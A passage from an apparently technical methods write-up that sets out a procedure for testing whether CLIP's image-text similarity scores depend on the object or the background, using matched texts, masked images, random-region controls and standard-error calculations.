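Sato and colleagues found that average similarity and accuracy diverged when they shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other to close the modality gap. Across ten datasets, accuracy improved up to a point and then fell, although the average embeddings kept getting closer. The shift raised some classes' scores more than others, and CLIP then tended to predict those classes too often, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. Weng and colleagues found a similar divergence with their swapped captions. Among captions that two annotators both judged wrong for the new photograph, a measure of broad agreement between images and texts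 fell only from 0.256 to 0.197, while how often the assigned match ranked first fell from 56.0% to 2.5%.

Margins also let us measure an edit's effect on a decision without estimating the baseline $b$, as long as the closest rival stays the same. Each text's baseline is the same before and after the edit, so it cancels out of the change in the margin.

The right score depends on how people will use the model. For classification, it is the difference between two texts' similarities to the same image. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) uses such a difference between a true caption and a false one, and treats its size as a sign of CLIP's confidence. Image search compares images against one text, so the relevant score is the difference between two images' similarities to that text. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) computes this difference for a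 matching and a non-matching image and recommends paying special attention to it. Here, one would compare the object-only image with the background-only image directly, which again cancels the text's baseline. A single text's similarity to an image matters by itself when a system applies a threshold to it, or uses it to supply training labels, as in Li and colleagues' method.

### A procedure for the test

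No single study described so far combines all of the following steps, though most of them have a precedent.

1. Choose the classes and photographs without looking at the model's errors. One can draw them at random, or choose them by how often the object and the setting occur together in captions. This rules out collections like CounterAnimal and Hard ImageNet, whose selection depended on a model. Include some photographs in unusual settings, since a misleading background can only show its effect there.

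2. Write five matched texts for each class, in the same style and at similar length where possible. The table below gives an example. Write two or three versions of each, because a difference no larger than the difference between versions means little.

3. Make an object-only and a background-only image of each photograph, with at least two fills that have different faults, such as the dataset's average colour and inpainting. Keep the object's size and position, and check a sample of the masks by eye.

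4. Make control images by removing a random region with the same area as the object. Sliding the object's mask to another part of the picture keeps its shape too. Use the same fills.

5. Score every image against all the texts and all the competing classes. Record the affinity, the margin and whether the prediction is right. Compare names with names and descriptions with descriptions when computing margins. Measure each text's baseline on unrelated images.

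6. Report the results for each class, along with the spread between photographs and the share of photographs whose score rose.

| Text | Example for a cougar | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | "an image of a cougar" | the usual prompt |
| Description | "a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head" | appearance without the name |
| Name and description | "an image of a cougar, a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head" | separates adding detail from dropping the name |
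| Surroundings | "a rocky hillside with dry scrub" | checks that the edits remove the background |
| Another class's description | "a large, golden cat with black rosettes and a long tail" | checks whether the response is specific to a cougar |

The combined text helps explain any difference between the name and the description. If its score changes with the edits as the name's score does, the name probably ties the score to the background. If the change is closer to that of the description's score, visual detail would be shifting the score towards the object even with the name present. Descriptions still need to be tested without the name, because accuracy barely depends on them when the name is included.

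The control region shows how much of a fall comes from damaging the picture. If $s_o$ is the affinity after removing the object and $s_r$ the affinity after removing a random region, the part of the fall that is specific to the object is

$$(s-s_o)-(s-s_r)=s_r-s_o$$

Suppose the original similarity is 0.27, removing the cougar lowers it to 0.13, and removing an equal area of hillside lowers it to 0.25. Removing the cougar lowers the similarity by 0.14 and removing the hillside lowers it by 0.02, so 0.12 of the drop is specific to the cougar. If the object fills more than half of the picture, the background is too small to remove an equal area, and these photographs need a separate analysis.

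Removing the background causes the same problem in most photographs, because the background usually fills more of the picture than the object does. One control is to score the text against an unrelated object of the same size, such as a teapot, on the same grey. This gives a baseline for mostly empty pictures. Another is to replace the background with one of the same kind, and then with one of a different kind, which shows the effect of the setting without leaving the picture empty. Xiao and colleagues made this second comparison on ImageNet-9.

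Spread between classes limits how far the result generalises. With $C$ classes and $n$ photographs per class, the standard error of the average change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_C^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{Cn}}$$

where $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation between classes and $\sigma_I$ the standard deviation between photographs of one class. Suppose these are 0.04 and 0.05. Fifteen classes with 1,000 photographs each give a standard error of 0.010, while 100 classes with 50 photographs each give 0.004 with a third as many photographs. An average can also conceal large differences between classes, as with the new backgrounds in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark.

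### Reading the results

Each conclusion needs its own pattern of results.

| Conclusion | Result that supports it |
|---|---|
| The text's score depends on the object | Removing the object lowers the affinity much more than removing a random region, with every fill |
| The text's score depends on the background | A different kind of background lowers the affinity more than another background of the same kind |
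| The description identifies the object | On object-only images, the correct description scores higher than those of similar classes |
| The classifier needs the background | Margins and accuracy fall when the background changes to a different kind, but not when it changes to another of the same kind |
| The background misleads the classifier | In unusual settings, margins and accuracy rise when the background is removed or replaced with a usual one |

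These conclusions can hold in any combination. In the invented otter example, the score depended heavily on the background although the classifier did not need it, and the score for the zebra's description depended strongly on the zebra but did not identify it.

Some results don't show whether the score depends on the object or the background. If filling the object with grey lowers the score a lot but inpainting it lowers the score only a little, the grey shape itself may have lowered the score, or the inpainting may have restored part of the object. Looking at the inpainted images can show which happened. If removing a random region lowers the score as much as removing the object, the test has found no effect of the object beyond that of damaging the image. If the text about the surroundings scores as high on object-only images as on the originals, the edit may have left some of the background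 in place, in which case a small change in the other scores proves little.

If the effect varies widely between classes, the result is also inconclusive about classes in general, even when the average effect is far from zero. It may still support a conclusion about particular classes if each has enough photographs and nobody chose them after seeing that their effects were large.

If removing either the object or the background alone barely changes the affinity, the result is ambiguous without a baseline. If the original affinity is close to the baseline, the text hardly matched the photograph to begin with. If the original affinity and the affinities after each removal are all well above the baseline, the object and the background may each be enough to keep the score high. Replacing both at once with an unrelated object and background tests this explanation, because the affinity should then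 fall to about the baseline.
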